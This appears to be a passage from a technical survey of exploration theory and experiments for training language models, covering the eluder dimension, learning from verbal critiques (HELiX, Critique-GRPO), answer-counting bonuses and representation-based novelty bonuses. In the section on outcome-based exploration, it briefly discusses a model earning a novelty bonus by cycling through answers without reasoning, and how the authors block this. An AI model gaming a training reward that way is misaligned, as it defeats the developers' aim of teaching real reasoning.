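None of these papers measures an eluder dimension for rewards over text. The results on localization, dueling bandits, bilinear preferences and imperfect judges all assume a suitable class or feature map, and their bounds are useful only if its dimension is small. Lee and colleagues add preliminary numerical experiments. Misra and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic data, where its regret was 12.3% lower than that of the next best method. They also tested it on a task in which the learner picks an image, rather than a text, to match a templated instruction. The low-rank assumption does not hold there, and the advantage was 4.8%.

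Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, ran experiments on text. Their theory assumes Bradley–Terry preferences with a reward that is linear in known features, such as those a pretrained language model computes before its last layer. The learner picks the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. It weights past comparisons by the slope of the link, so saturated ones count for little. The loss on the worst prompt falls like 1/√T and grows with the square root of 1/μ, whereas an earlier method's loss grew with 1/μ. When the largest reward difference is 6, these factors are about 20 and 405.

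They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, the better response wins almost every comparison, and a single feature explains this on all prompts but one. With a million prompts and 10,000 random comparisons, there is a 98% chance that the learner never sees the odd prompt and that the better response wins every comparison. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on that feature, which gives the wrong answer on the odd prompt and loses a reward of 13.8. The measure considers only this worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is about 0.00001.

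Das and colleagues tested a batch version of the algorithm with two small language models, GPT-2 on film reviews and gemma-2b on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. It did better than random prompt selection in both cases, which is evidence that choosing comparisons carefully reduces the need for human labels on real text. The results are weak evidence for a small dimension, since picking uncertain comparisons could help even if preferences were only roughly linear in the features. The algorithm also chooses among given responses to each prompt, so it does not have to find good texts itself.

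## Multi-step solutions corrected in words

A comparison between two texts gives the learner at most one bit, but a comment such as "step 4 is wrong" can rule out a vast number of texts at once. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the eluder dimension to such comments. The extended measure, called the transfer eluder dimension, applies to a learner that reads comments and never sees a score. A later version appeared at ICML 2026 as *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*.

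### Hypotheses and the verifier

In each round, the learner plays an action a and receives a comment o. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which counts towards regret but is hidden from the learner.

A hypothesis η is a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine, for every action a, the reward r_η(a) and the distribution of comments on that action. For film recommendations, it could be a description of the user's tastes. The learner has a set of hypotheses, which we again assume includes the true one (realizability). The learner can work out the rewards each hypothesis implies, but it doesn't have to predict the comments, because predicting someone's exact words is much harder than judging whether they fit a hypothesis.

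A verifier assigns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the comment o on action a is consistent with η. For example, suppose the learner summarizes a story and a reader objects that the summary leaves out the main character's motivation. A grading rubric η that requires the character's motivation then has a loss of 0, and a rubric that checks only the length has a positive loss. In practice, the verifier could be a language model.

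Xu and colleagues assume that feedback is unbiased, meaning that if η is the true hypothesis, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss on the comments about any action. The verifier may still misread individual comments. If it misreads a tenth of them at random, the true hypothesis may have an average loss of 0.1, but the assumption still holds as long as no other hypothesis has a lower average loss. It fails if the misreadings consistently favour a wrong hypothesis.

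### The transfer eluder dimension

An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ with

Σ ( E[ ℓ(aᵢ, o, η) ] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², summed over i = 1, …, n,

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. The average E is over the comments that aᵢ would receive if η′ were true, and ℓ_min(aᵢ) is the lowest average loss of any hypothesis on those comments. Subtracting it removes the loss that comes from noise alone. In words, if η fits the comments on the old actions almost as well as any hypothesis could, it must also give nearly the right reward for the new one.

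The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-transfer dependent on those before it. The ordinary eluder dimension uses rewards for both the earlier actions and the new one. The transfer version uses comments instead of rewards for the earlier actions, so it measures how well comments transfer to rewards.

### Four kinds of comment on a hidden solution

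Xu and colleagues' main example is a problem with one correct solution of L steps and |S| candidates for each step. The reward is 1 for the fully correct solution and 0 for anything else, so the possible reward functions form a needle class. With |S| = 100 and L = 10, there are 100^10 = 10^20 possible solutions.

| Comment on a failed attempt | Order of the dimension | With 100 candidates and 10 steps |
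|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | \|S\|^L | 10^20 |
| The first wrong step | \|S\| · L | 1,000 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 10 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

If the learner hears only that an attempt failed, the comment is the same as the reward, and the dimension is the ordinary eluder dimension of a needle class.

If the comment is "step 1 is wrong", the learner can rule out all 10^18 solutions that start with the same step. It can then try other candidates for step 1 until the comment is about a later step, which shows that step 1 is right. Each step takes at most 99 failures, so the learner finds the solution after at most 990 failed attempts. The dimension is a sum over the steps instead of a product because the learner can find each step before searching for the next.

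A correction gives the learner the right step, so it doesn't have to search among the candidates. After being told "step 1 should be to square both sides", the learner keeps that step, and any further failure must come from a later one. It can therefore fail at most ten times, even with a million candidates per step. If the comment contains the whole solution, the learner fails at most once.

These values require one change to the printed definition, which allows any two hypotheses to form a pair. Under that definition, naming the first wrong step hardly helps. If two possible solutions differ only in their last step, an attempt has the same first wrong step under both, unless it is identical to one of them. A sequence can use a new pair like this for each new attempt, so its length is still close to 10^20. The proof for this case keeps the true solution fixed, as in the variant of the eluder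 dimension introduced earlier, and the regret bound needs only this variant.

For responses of 100 tokens with 50,000 candidates each, the same calculation gives 10^470 with pass-or-fail feedback, 5 million with feedback that identifies the first wrong token, and 100 with corrections. Feedback on every step would help even more than feedback on the first mistake alone. Xu and colleagues consider a hidden string of binary digits and feedback that marks each digit as right or wrong. One attempt reveals the entire string, so the dimension is 1. With 100 candidates per step, a learner with such marks could search all ten steps in parallel and would fail at most 99 times.

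Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, measured a similar effect in the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their algorithm, TRACE, looks for hidden requirements such as "position 2 is red". In the first version, it learns only whether a comment contradicts the requirements it is testing. In the second, the comment can also name a violated requirement. When they increased the number of colours from 3 to 20 in a game with three positions, the average number of candidate requirements TRACE had to test rose from 9 to 51 in the first version and from 4 to 18 in the second.

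The example assumes a single correct solution, which makes it simpler than most real tasks. A mathematical problem usually has many correct solutions, and a step can be true but lead nowhere, in which case "the first wrong step" has no clear meaning. The critic must also be able to find the error, which may take as much skill as solving the problem.

### When comments are no harder than scores

Comments can also be less useful than scores. If they are random text, the learner never finds out anything about the rewards. Xu and colleagues call feedback discriminative if there is a constant C such that, for every true hypothesis η, every alternative η′ and every action a,

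( r_η(a) − r_η′(a) )² ≤ C · ( E[ ℓ(a, o, η′) ] − ℓ_min(a) ),

where the comments now come from η. This means that whenever two hypotheses disagree about a reward, the comments on that action expose the wrong one to a corresponding degree.

Under this condition, the transfer eluder dimension, computed with the loss multiplied by C, is at most the ordinary eluder dimension of the reward class. This holds because if the multiplied losses on the earlier actions sum to at most ε², the squared reward differences do too. Every sequence that counts for the transfer dimension therefore also counts for the ordinary one.

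A comment that ends with "7 out of 10" meets the condition if the verifier compares this score with the one each hypothesis predicts. But if the verifier responds only weakly to a wrong reward, the constant C is large, and the regret bound grows with √C. According to Xu and colleagues, pairwise preferences do not meet the condition in general. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, where comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

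### HELiX

Xu and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm called HELiX, short for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration". Each round has three steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses whose average loss on all comments so far is within a small margin of the lowest.
2. Check whether some action is best under every remaining hypothesis. If so, play it.
3. Otherwise apply optimism: find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and play its best action.

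The regret analysis follows the counting argument for ordinary optimism, with the transfer eluder dimension in place of the eluder dimension. It leads to a bound of about 2√(3 · dim · β · T), where β is the margin in total loss that keeps the true hypothesis in the set. The only general assumption about the loss is that it lies between 0 and 1. Chance can then shift the total loss over T rounds by an amount of order √T, so β has to be of order √(T log N), where N is the covering number of the hypotheses. This gives

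Regret ≤ order of T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim,

up to logarithmic factors.

The usual √T rate returns when β no longer grows with T. Xu and colleagues prove this for a squared loss. In their theorem, a known function maps each comment to a score whose average equals the reward, and the verifier squares the difference between this score and a hypothesis's predicted reward. A wrong hypothesis then accumulates loss faster than noise can obscure it. But this verifier uses only the score, so the transfer eluder dimension equals the ordinary one and the words have no advantage over a number. Xu and colleagues add that other strongly convex losses also allow √T.

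The general bound is very loose for the hidden solution. With 10^20 hypotheses, log N is about 46. If comments name the first wrong step, the dimension is 990, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after

T = 10^4 · 46 · 990² ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 rounds.

A learner that discards every contradicted solution makes at most 990 mistakes, so its average regret is at most 0.1 after 9,900 rounds. The bound is much larger because it allows for noisy comments, whereas one contradiction is conclusive in this example.

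Systematic misreading is more harmful than noise. Suppose the true hypothesis's average loss can exceed the lowest average loss by Δ. Xu and colleagues say that the regret bound then gains a term proportional to T√Δ. Widening the margin in their general bound to allow for Δ gives a term of order T · √(Δ · dim). At a dimension of 990, the guarantee is useless once Δ reaches about 0.001.

### An infinite dimension in a trivial problem

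Suppose every comment names a best action, whatever the learner has just played, but gives no information about the other rewards, which can take any values. The learner can then play the named action from the second round on. The transfer eluder dimension is still infinite, because no number of comments determines the rewards of the other actions. Since the learner never observes rewards, the same action can appear in the sequence any number of times, which is impossible in an ordinary eluder sequence.

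Xu and colleagues give this example. HELiX handles it in its second step, because all the remaining hypotheses agree that the named action is best. Optimism alone can fail, because if some hypothesis gives another action an equally high reward, an optimistic learner may keep playing that action and never receive a comment that corrects the mistake.

The transfer eluder dimension is small for the hidden solution because only one solution has a reward of 1, so a comment that names it also reveals that all other rewards are 0. If there were several correct solutions of unequal quality, naming the best would solve the learner's problem, but the dimension would still be large. A large dimension therefore does not prove that a problem is hard. Turning the dimension into a lower bound is an open problem, and Xu and colleagues suggest using the information that comments contain about the best action.

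### Battleship and Minesweeper

HELiX as defined would have to search all hypotheses, so Xu and colleagues approximated it with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. In each turn, the model proposes three hypotheses that fit the history and one action for each. It then rates every action under every hypothesis. If one action has the top rating under all three hypotheses, the program plays it. Otherwise, the program plays the action with the highest single rating and, if there is a tie, chooses the one the model proposed first.

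The experimenters tested HELiX on two games with at most 20 turns. In Battleship the player has to sink three hidden ships, and in Minesweeper it has to uncover safe squares without hitting a mine. After each move the model received the outcome and an updated map, but not the points used to measure success. The baseline asked the model for one hypothesis and one action. Another version of HELiX skipped the check for agreement.

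HELiX earned more total reward in both games than either the baseline or the version without the check. It used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so some of its lead over the baseline may come from extra computation. Extra computation can't explain its lead over the version without the check, which used even more tokens. This is reasonable evidence that checking for agreement among several hypotheses helps.

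The games are much weaker evidence for the theory. Nobody measured the transfer eluder dimension, and Xu and colleagues point out that it cannot be estimated directly when a language model does the learning. The actions were squares on a small grid, and the feedback came from a program with fixed rules instead of a critic who might be vague or wrong. The theory assumes fixed rewards, but the rewards changed during play because hitting the same part of a ship twice earns no additional reward.

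It is also unclear how optimistic the program was. The model had to rate whether an action was "aligned with the hypothesis", not how much reward it would earn, so each action tends to get a rating close to 1 under the hypothesis that produced it. When several actions tie for the highest rating, the program plays the model's first proposal, which the baseline might have chosen anyway. Xu and colleagues tried a variant that breaks such ties by comparing each action's rating with those of random actions, and it did even better.

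### Whether a language model reads comments correctly

The practical version of HELiX relies on the language model to propose varied hypotheses consistent with the history, choose a good action for each, and rate actions fairly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not do this, and that the evidence on the quality of the models' hypotheses is mixed.

As a partial check, they went through ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in about 96% of turns. Three proposals could hardly include the full ship layout that often, so the check presumably accepted partial descriptions, such as the direction in which a ship extends. The theory requires a hypothesis that determines every reward, and the true one must survive every round because HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has discarded. If the misses were independent, a 96% rate would mean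 that the true hypothesis was missing at least once in more than half of all 20-turn games. The practical version can recover because it gets new hypotheses from the model each turn.

The published transcripts contain some clear errors. In one, the model looks for a ship of two cells, although the game's ships have three, four and five. In another, it proposes that a ship may run vertically after hitting three adjacent cells of that ship in one row. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which a model can interpret new evidence to fit its initial hypothesis instead of using the evidence to test it. In these experiments, only about 22% of exploration steps were strategic when the models had no examples to follow.

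To guard against misreading, TRACE treats a requirement taken from a comment as a proposal. It tries several actions that satisfy the requirement and adopts it only if none of the resulting comments contradict it. Li and colleagues tested this on film recommendations by replacing half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones. TRACE still succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted requirements immediately.

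The safeguard works only if the program can recognize a contradiction, which is also the verifier's task in HELiX. In the version of TRACE that does not use named requirements, when Li and colleagues replaced their rule-based detector with a language model, the share of runs that ever found an acceptable list fell from 57% to 21%. A better model might do better, but the result shows that a verifier's errors can cancel much of the comments' benefit.

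### Critique-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues use the transfer eluder dimension to argue for training language models with critiques. GRPO gets no learning signal from a question when all sampled responses fail. In that case, Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, prompts the model to revise each response using a critique of it. The method then trains the model on a mix of original responses and revisions, favoring correct revisions.

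The argument uses the values from the hidden-solution example. A learner that searches d possibilities uniformly has an estimated chance of 1 − exp(−M/d) of succeeding within M attempts. With ten steps, 100 candidates for each step and 10,000 attempts, the learner is almost certain to succeed if critiques identify the first wrong step. If it learns only that it failed, its chance is about 10^−16.

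They also compared three kinds of critique on questions that a trained model had failed four times in a row. For each kind, the table shows the share of these questions that the model then answered correctly at least once, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks after training with that kind of critique.

| Critique | Corrected by Qwen2.5-7B | Corrected by Qwen3-8B | Score of Qwen2.5-7B after training |
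|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | 7.1% | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| "Incorrect" and the final answer | 6.9% | 10.7% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 55.4% | 20.0% | 47.1% |

Ordinary GRPO reached 41.2%, and a variant without some of its biases reached 42.7%. Training got worse when the researchers reversed the verdicts in the critiques, so the content of the critiques matters, not just the extra text.

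The most detailed critiques helped most, which agrees with the theory. But these critiques often do more than locate a mistake. In a published example, the critic, GPT-4o, goes through the errors, outlines the correct approach and gives the final answer. This is closer to showing the solution than to naming the first wrong step, so part of the gain may come from the critic's ability to solve the problem.

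The estimate of success also assumes a uniform search, which language models don't perform. Each failed question received four revisions, and with 1,000 possibilities, four uniform attempts would succeed about 0.4% of the time. The actual rate of 55% depends heavily on the model's prior information about plausible solutions, which the transfer eluder dimension doesn't account for unless the hypothesis class includes it.

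## Experiments that explore by final answer or by hidden states

A model can write an enormous number of arguments for a competition problem. If the checker compares only the final answer, all arguments that end in the same answer get the same reward, so a learner can explore answers instead of texts. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) used this idea in training in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They found that, even with many samples, a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

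### A bandit with few outcomes

Their bandit model has K actions, which stand for reasoning traces, and m outcomes, which stand for final answers. Each action a leads to one outcome o(a), and its average reward depends only on that outcome:

f\*(a) = μ(o(a)), with m much smaller than K.

The learner sees the outcome only after playing the action. One might hope that regret would then depend on m and not on K, but Song and colleagues prove that this is false without a further assumption. Suppose that s of the K actions lead to the best outcome, which pays Δ more than any other, and that the learner cannot tell in advance which actions these are. It loses Δ in every round until it finds one of them, so its regret is at least of order

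Δ · min{ T, K/s }.

If only one of a million traces leads to the right answer, the search takes on the order of a million rounds, even if there are only two possible answers. If every answer has the same number of traces, K/s equals m, the number of possible answers, and the search takes on the order of m rounds.

Strong generalization is the assumption that removes K in general. Once the learner has seen an outcome, it can identify every action that leads there and can return to that outcome or avoid it. Each new trial can reveal a new outcome, so the learner has seen all of them after at most m rounds. From then on it runs ordinary UCB with one action per outcome, and its regret is at most of order √(mT log T). With 50 answers, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 5,000 rounds on a question.

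Song and colleagues call this assumption idealized and also analyse a weaker one, in which the learner can exclude only a share ρ of the actions behind each wrong answer. This adds a term of about (1 − ρ)/p to the regret bound, where p is the share of all actions that lead to the best outcome. If p is one in a million and ρ is 90%, the term is about 100,000. The printed proof omits the rounds in which the learner first meets each wrong answer, but there are fewer than m of these, so the order of the bound is still correct. Both assumptions concern how well the learner generalizes, not how the rewards behave.

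The eluder dimension is easy to bound here if the learner can read the final answer from any text. Every text is then dependent on an earlier text with the same answer, so the dimension is at most the number of possible answers. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which limits the dimension to 1,000 per question. The dimension is this small only because the checker grades nothing but the answer. A learner could submit 0, 1, 2 and so on without any reasoning and learn nothing useful for the next question. To prevent the model from earning the bonus this way, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the update and train only the reasoning before it.

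### What counting answers achieved

The basic method adds a bonus to the reward for correctness, proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given this answer to this question. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, trained on either 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset or 3,840 harder ones from DAPO. The test questions came from MATH and two competitions, and the baseline was GRPO.

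With this bonus, the models solved more training questions but did not reliably do better on the tests. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalization. UCB revisits actions because rewards are usually noisy, but when the checker makes no errors, one failure is enough to show that an answer is wrong. They therefore tried subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. Another variant ignores past answers and penalizes repeats within the current batch. The table shows the share of test questions solved in one attempt at the best point in training, averaged over three runs.

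| Model and training data | GRPO | Plain bonus | Bonus minus constant | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama, DAPO | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen, DAPO | 40.3% | 39.7% | 41.9% | 41.3% |

The better variants improve results consistently but modestly. With 32 attempts per question, the batch penalty also beat GRPO at the end of training in all four settings. For example, Llama on DAPO scored 41.0% with the batch penalty and 36.2% with GRPO.

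Part of the benefit may come from preventing a loss of variety in the model's answers. GRPO causes this loss even on questions the model has never solved. Those questions produce no updates of their own, so the loss must spread from the solved ones. A bonus that counteracts it could help even if there were many possible answers.

Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 attempts. With the bonuses, it solved more of these questions during training, but no method meaningfully improved test results. Finding right answers is evidently not enough for the model to learn reasoning that works on other questions.

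### A bonus for new directions

Most essays have no final answer to count. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, look for novelty in a model's hidden states instead. (Dylan Foster is also an author of the papers on the DEC.) Their method, RepExp, represents a response by a vector h, the average of the model's last-layer hidden states over all tokens. It compresses this vector to 512 numbers with a random projection and subtracts the average over all candidate responses. If h₁, …, hₙ are the vectors of the responses chosen so far, the elliptical bonus of a new response is

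hᵀ V⁻¹ h, with V = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ.

The same expression appeared in the proof that linear classes have a small eluder dimension, where it had to exceed 1/2 for every independent action. If the reward is linear in h, the learner's uncertainty about the reward is proportional to the square root of the bonus.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, λ = 1, and the learner has chosen three responses with the vector (1, 0), perhaps three algebraic solutions to the same problem. Then V is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and a response with vector (0.6, 0.8) has a bonus of 0.36/4 + 0.64/1 = 0.73. The table leaves out the subtraction of the average.

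| Candidate | Bonus after three choices of (1, 0) | Bonus after also choosing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The learner picks (0, 1) next because its estimates are most uncertain in that direction. This choice also lowers the bonus of (0.6, 0.8), which points partly the same way.

A bonus based on average hidden states can miss small differences that matter. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign may have almost the same average, so after choosing one, the method treats the other as nearly redundant.

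### Gains and failures of RepExp

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. For most tasks, they sampled 6,400 responses per question, used RepExp to choose which to check, and counted the checks needed to find a correct one. The baseline checked responses in random order. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved this count by more than 50% on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming tasks and a number puzzle. With another model, Phi-4, RepExp needed a third as many checks as the baseline on the hardest puzzles.

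The method requires fewer checks but no less computation, because the model still has to write the whole pool of responses. It didn't help, or made results worse, with weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses then look novel without being correct. When the bonus was used to steer the model as it wrote, the model solved fewer questions than with ordinary sampling until the budget exceeded about 500 to 600 attempts.

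During training, RepExp adds a small multiple of its bonus to the reward in GRPO. Trained this way, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many AIME problems in 80 attempts as the model trained with GRPO alone did in 256. With many attempts, GRPO alone did worse than the untrained model, while GRPO with the bonus did at least as well as the untrained model. A simpler bonus for improbable responses worked slightly better than RepExp on the AIME with fewer than 64 attempts. RepExp also lengthened each training step by about 37%.

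Tuyls and colleagues switched the bonus off whenever all eight responses to a question were wrong, because it hurt performance in those cases. The gains therefore come from questions the model can already solve at least occasionally, although exploration would be most valuable on the others.

### Other explanations for the gains

These results are consistent with the view that rewards over text vary along few directions, but they do not test it directly, because RepExp never uses the results of earlier checks to choose which responses to check next. A learner that relied on linear rewards would fit a reward function to those results and use it to predict which responses are correct.

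Removing near-duplicates can produce the same gain. Suppose 95% of a pool of responses repeats one wrong solution, 4% is split among three other wrong solutions, and 1% is correct. Checking responses at random takes about 100 checks on average to find a correct one, while checking one response of each kind takes at most five. That limit holds regardless of how the rewards of the five kinds are related.

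The training version is even further from the linear theory. It recomputes V from the eight responses in each group, so V does not reflect what the learner found out earlier. Subtracting their average leaves eight vectors that span at most seven directions, so the bonus cannot show whether the reward depends on ten directions or on a thousand.

Comparisons with other kinds of novelty bonus support this caution. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that trains separate explorer models with a novelty bonus. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The baseline, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO.

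| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 45.6% |
| DAPO with four times as many steps | 47.3% |
| Explorers, distance to the nearest earlier responses | 47.4% |
| Explorers, elliptical bonus | 48.1% |
| Explorers, random network distillation | 48.9% |

Random network distillation measures how badly one network predicts the output of a second, randomly initialized network. It did best, although it does not assume linear rewards. Longer training alone produced about two thirds of the improvement seen with the elliptical bonus. Adding a novelty bonus directly to DAPO's reward, much as RepExp does with GRPO, made results worse.

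A pretrained model's attempts may also be varied enough already. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for agents that search for documents, rewarding an attempt if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. On one category of problems, the model trained with this bonus could solve four new problems but could no longer solve three others. Training without the bonus gave a larger net gain. The untrained model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so the bonus could add little variety.

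For open-ended text, the evidence is less favourable. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a frozen copy of the same model to compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. When they added the RepExp bonus, the trained model's win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on one benchmark and from 69.3% to 48.9% on another. The score on a third rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2. These results come from one small model in one setting, but story writing is closer to the case of interest than mathematics with a known answer.

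### How many directions the texts use

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) connects the bonus more closely to the linear theory. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences with a reward that is linear in d hidden-state features, and applies an elliptical bonus to the difference between two responses. The regret bound is of order d√T, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the weights and with a further term for the size of the reward class. If the comparisons cover all directions well, √d replaces d.

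In experiments with Llama-3-8B, a reward model supplied the preferences. After three rounds of training, the method won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model on prompts like those used in training. Ordinary preference training reached 72.5% and the best earlier exploration method 73.2%. These differences are not much larger than the reported variation of about half a point.

They also examined how the collected comparisons spread over the 512 feature directions. Their measure is the effective dimension, which is 512 if the comparisons vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one:

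d_eff = (v₁ + … + v₅₁₂)² / (v₁² + … + v₅₁₂²),

where vᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. They report that d_eff is between 73% and 81% of 512, depending on the training method. But they also report that the ten strongest directions contain between 59% and 69% of all variation, and both cannot be true. If ten directions contain 69%, the effective dimension is at most 10/0.69² ≈ 21, or 4% of 512. With a share of 59%, it is at most 29.

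If the shares are correct, the comparisons vary mostly in a few dozen directions. By the formula d²/0.1², a linear learner would need about 84,000 scores to reach an average regret of 0.1 with 29 directions, compared with 26 million with 512.

However, the effective dimension describes the models' texts, not the rewards those texts receive. A reward can depend strongly on a direction in which the texts hardly vary, such as one that distinguishes a correct sign from a wrong one. A learner that ignored this direction would miss the difference.

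### Rewards that appear level by level

Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, study a reward class in which a learner discovers each difficulty only after overcoming the previous one. In a proof, for example, one may first have to find the right theorem, then a way to apply it, and only then the details of the algebra. They represent responses as points in a d-dimensional cube, where responses that begin the same way lie together in a smaller cube. The reward is

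f(y) = c₁h₁(y) + c₂h₂(y) + …, with cᵢ proportional to i^−γ and γ > 1.

The function h₁ is smooth and covers the whole cube. h₂ is zero outside a small cube around the best point of h₁, h₃ is zero outside a still smaller cube inside that one, and so on. From the second level on, each function averages to zero over its own cube, so coarse observations of a region reveal nothing about deeper levels. The learner may submit only the beginning of a response, in which case it observes the average reward of random continuations, plus noise.

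Regret here means the gap between the final policy's average reward and the best possible reward. Its rate follows from a count of the scores needed at each level. To resolve level i, the learner has to detect differences of order i^−γ, which takes about i^(2γ) noisy scores. Reaching level H therefore takes about H^(2γ+1) scores in total. With n scores the learner reaches level n^(1/(2γ+1)), and the remaining levels have a total weight of order H^−(γ−1). This gives

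Regret ≈ n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)).

Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that a learner with a transformer as its reward model achieves this rate for a fixed number of prompts, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound for every learner, including those that choose each query based on all earlier results. For γ = 2, the regret falls as n^(−1/5), so reaching a regret of 0.01 takes about 10^10 scores, ignoring constants.

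A learner that samples all its responses from a fixed distribution does far worse. Random responses almost never enter the deeper cubes, so the learner gets no information about the rewards there. Its regret can fall as slowly as 1/(log n)^(γ−1). For γ = 2, reaching a regret of 0.01 would take e^100, or about 10^43, scores.

These rates apply if training penalizes departures from the original model weakly or not at all. With a stronger penalty and a large budget, the shape of the reward near the best response becomes the main difficulty, and the rate is n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where α measures smoothness. For α = 1 and d = 20, reducing the regret tenfold takes 10^11 times as many scores.

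The paper does not compute an eluder dimension, but under the original definition it can be very large for such a class. Suppose ten levels matter and each of the first nine has 100 possible places for the next cube. The tenth level could then appear in any of 100^9 = 10^18 cubes. As with comments that name the first wrong step, we can choose a new pair of functions for each cube that differ only inside it, so at a fine enough accuracy a response there is independent of all the others. The variant that keeps the true function fixed again rules out this construction.

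The model relies on partial credit. If only a fully correct proof earned a reward, the problem would be a needle-in-a-haystack search. Nishikawa and Suzuki report no experiments, so it remains open how often real rewards fit the model. They also treat the rewards of different prompts as unrelated, so the number of scores needed grows with the number of prompts.

### How to measure the dimension

None of these papers measures the eluder dimension or the DEC of rewards over text. One could estimate both from a table of scores, as follows.

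1. Fix a reward class, for example 1,000 graders. Each could be a language model with its own written rubric, or a reward model trained on a different person's ratings.
2. Have every grader score the same 10,000 texts between 0 and 1. Include some texts with small alterations, such as a changed sign in a proof, since these may get very different scores.
3. Choose an accuracy, say ε = 0.1. For each of the 499,500 pairs of graders, keep a running sum of their squared differences on the texts selected so far. A pair stays in play while its sum is at most ε² = 0.01.
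4. Select a text on which some pair still in play differs by more than 0.1. If several texts qualify, take the one that eliminates the fewest pairs. Repeat until no text qualifies.

Each selected text is by definition independent of the earlier ones, so the length of the sequence is a lower bound on the eluder dimension of this class. Other starting texts may lead to longer sequences, so it helps to run the search from many of them.

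How this length grows with the number of graders matters more than its value for one table. Even 1,000 graders with random, unrelated scores would give a sequence of only about ten texts, because each selected text would eliminate most of the remaining pairs. As more such graders were added, the length would grow with the logarithm of their number until it approached the number of texts. For graders who share a ten-item checklist and differ only in the points per item, the length should level off. At the other extreme, 1,000 needle graders would give 999 independent texts. Running the search on these artificial classes first would show whether it can distinguish them.

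For linear rewards on hidden states, one can consider all weight vectors up to a given length instead of sampling graders, and use convex optimization to compute the largest difference still possible on each text. This would show how much smaller the dimension is for real texts than the general bound for 4,096 features.

The experiment should also estimate the DEC, because a long sequence would not prove that exploration is hard, as the cheating code showed. If squared differences replace the Hellinger distance, the game that defines the DEC is a linear program for a finite table. Standard software can solve it for 1,000 graders and 10,000 texts. The reference function could be the average of all graders, and repeating the calculation with other reference functions would guard against an unusually easy choice. If the minimum is close to C/γ over a range of γ, then C plays the same role as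 the number of unrelated actions or linear features in the earlier formulas.

Both estimates depend on the pool of texts. A narrow peak in the reward doesn't affect them if no text in the pool reaches it, so a small estimate could be misleading for a learner that later writes very different texts. Adding texts from models at several stages of training would reduce this risk. The graders also have to resemble the real overseer, so before relying on a small dimension, a developer should check whether some grader in the class matches the overseer's scores on texts not used to choose the class.
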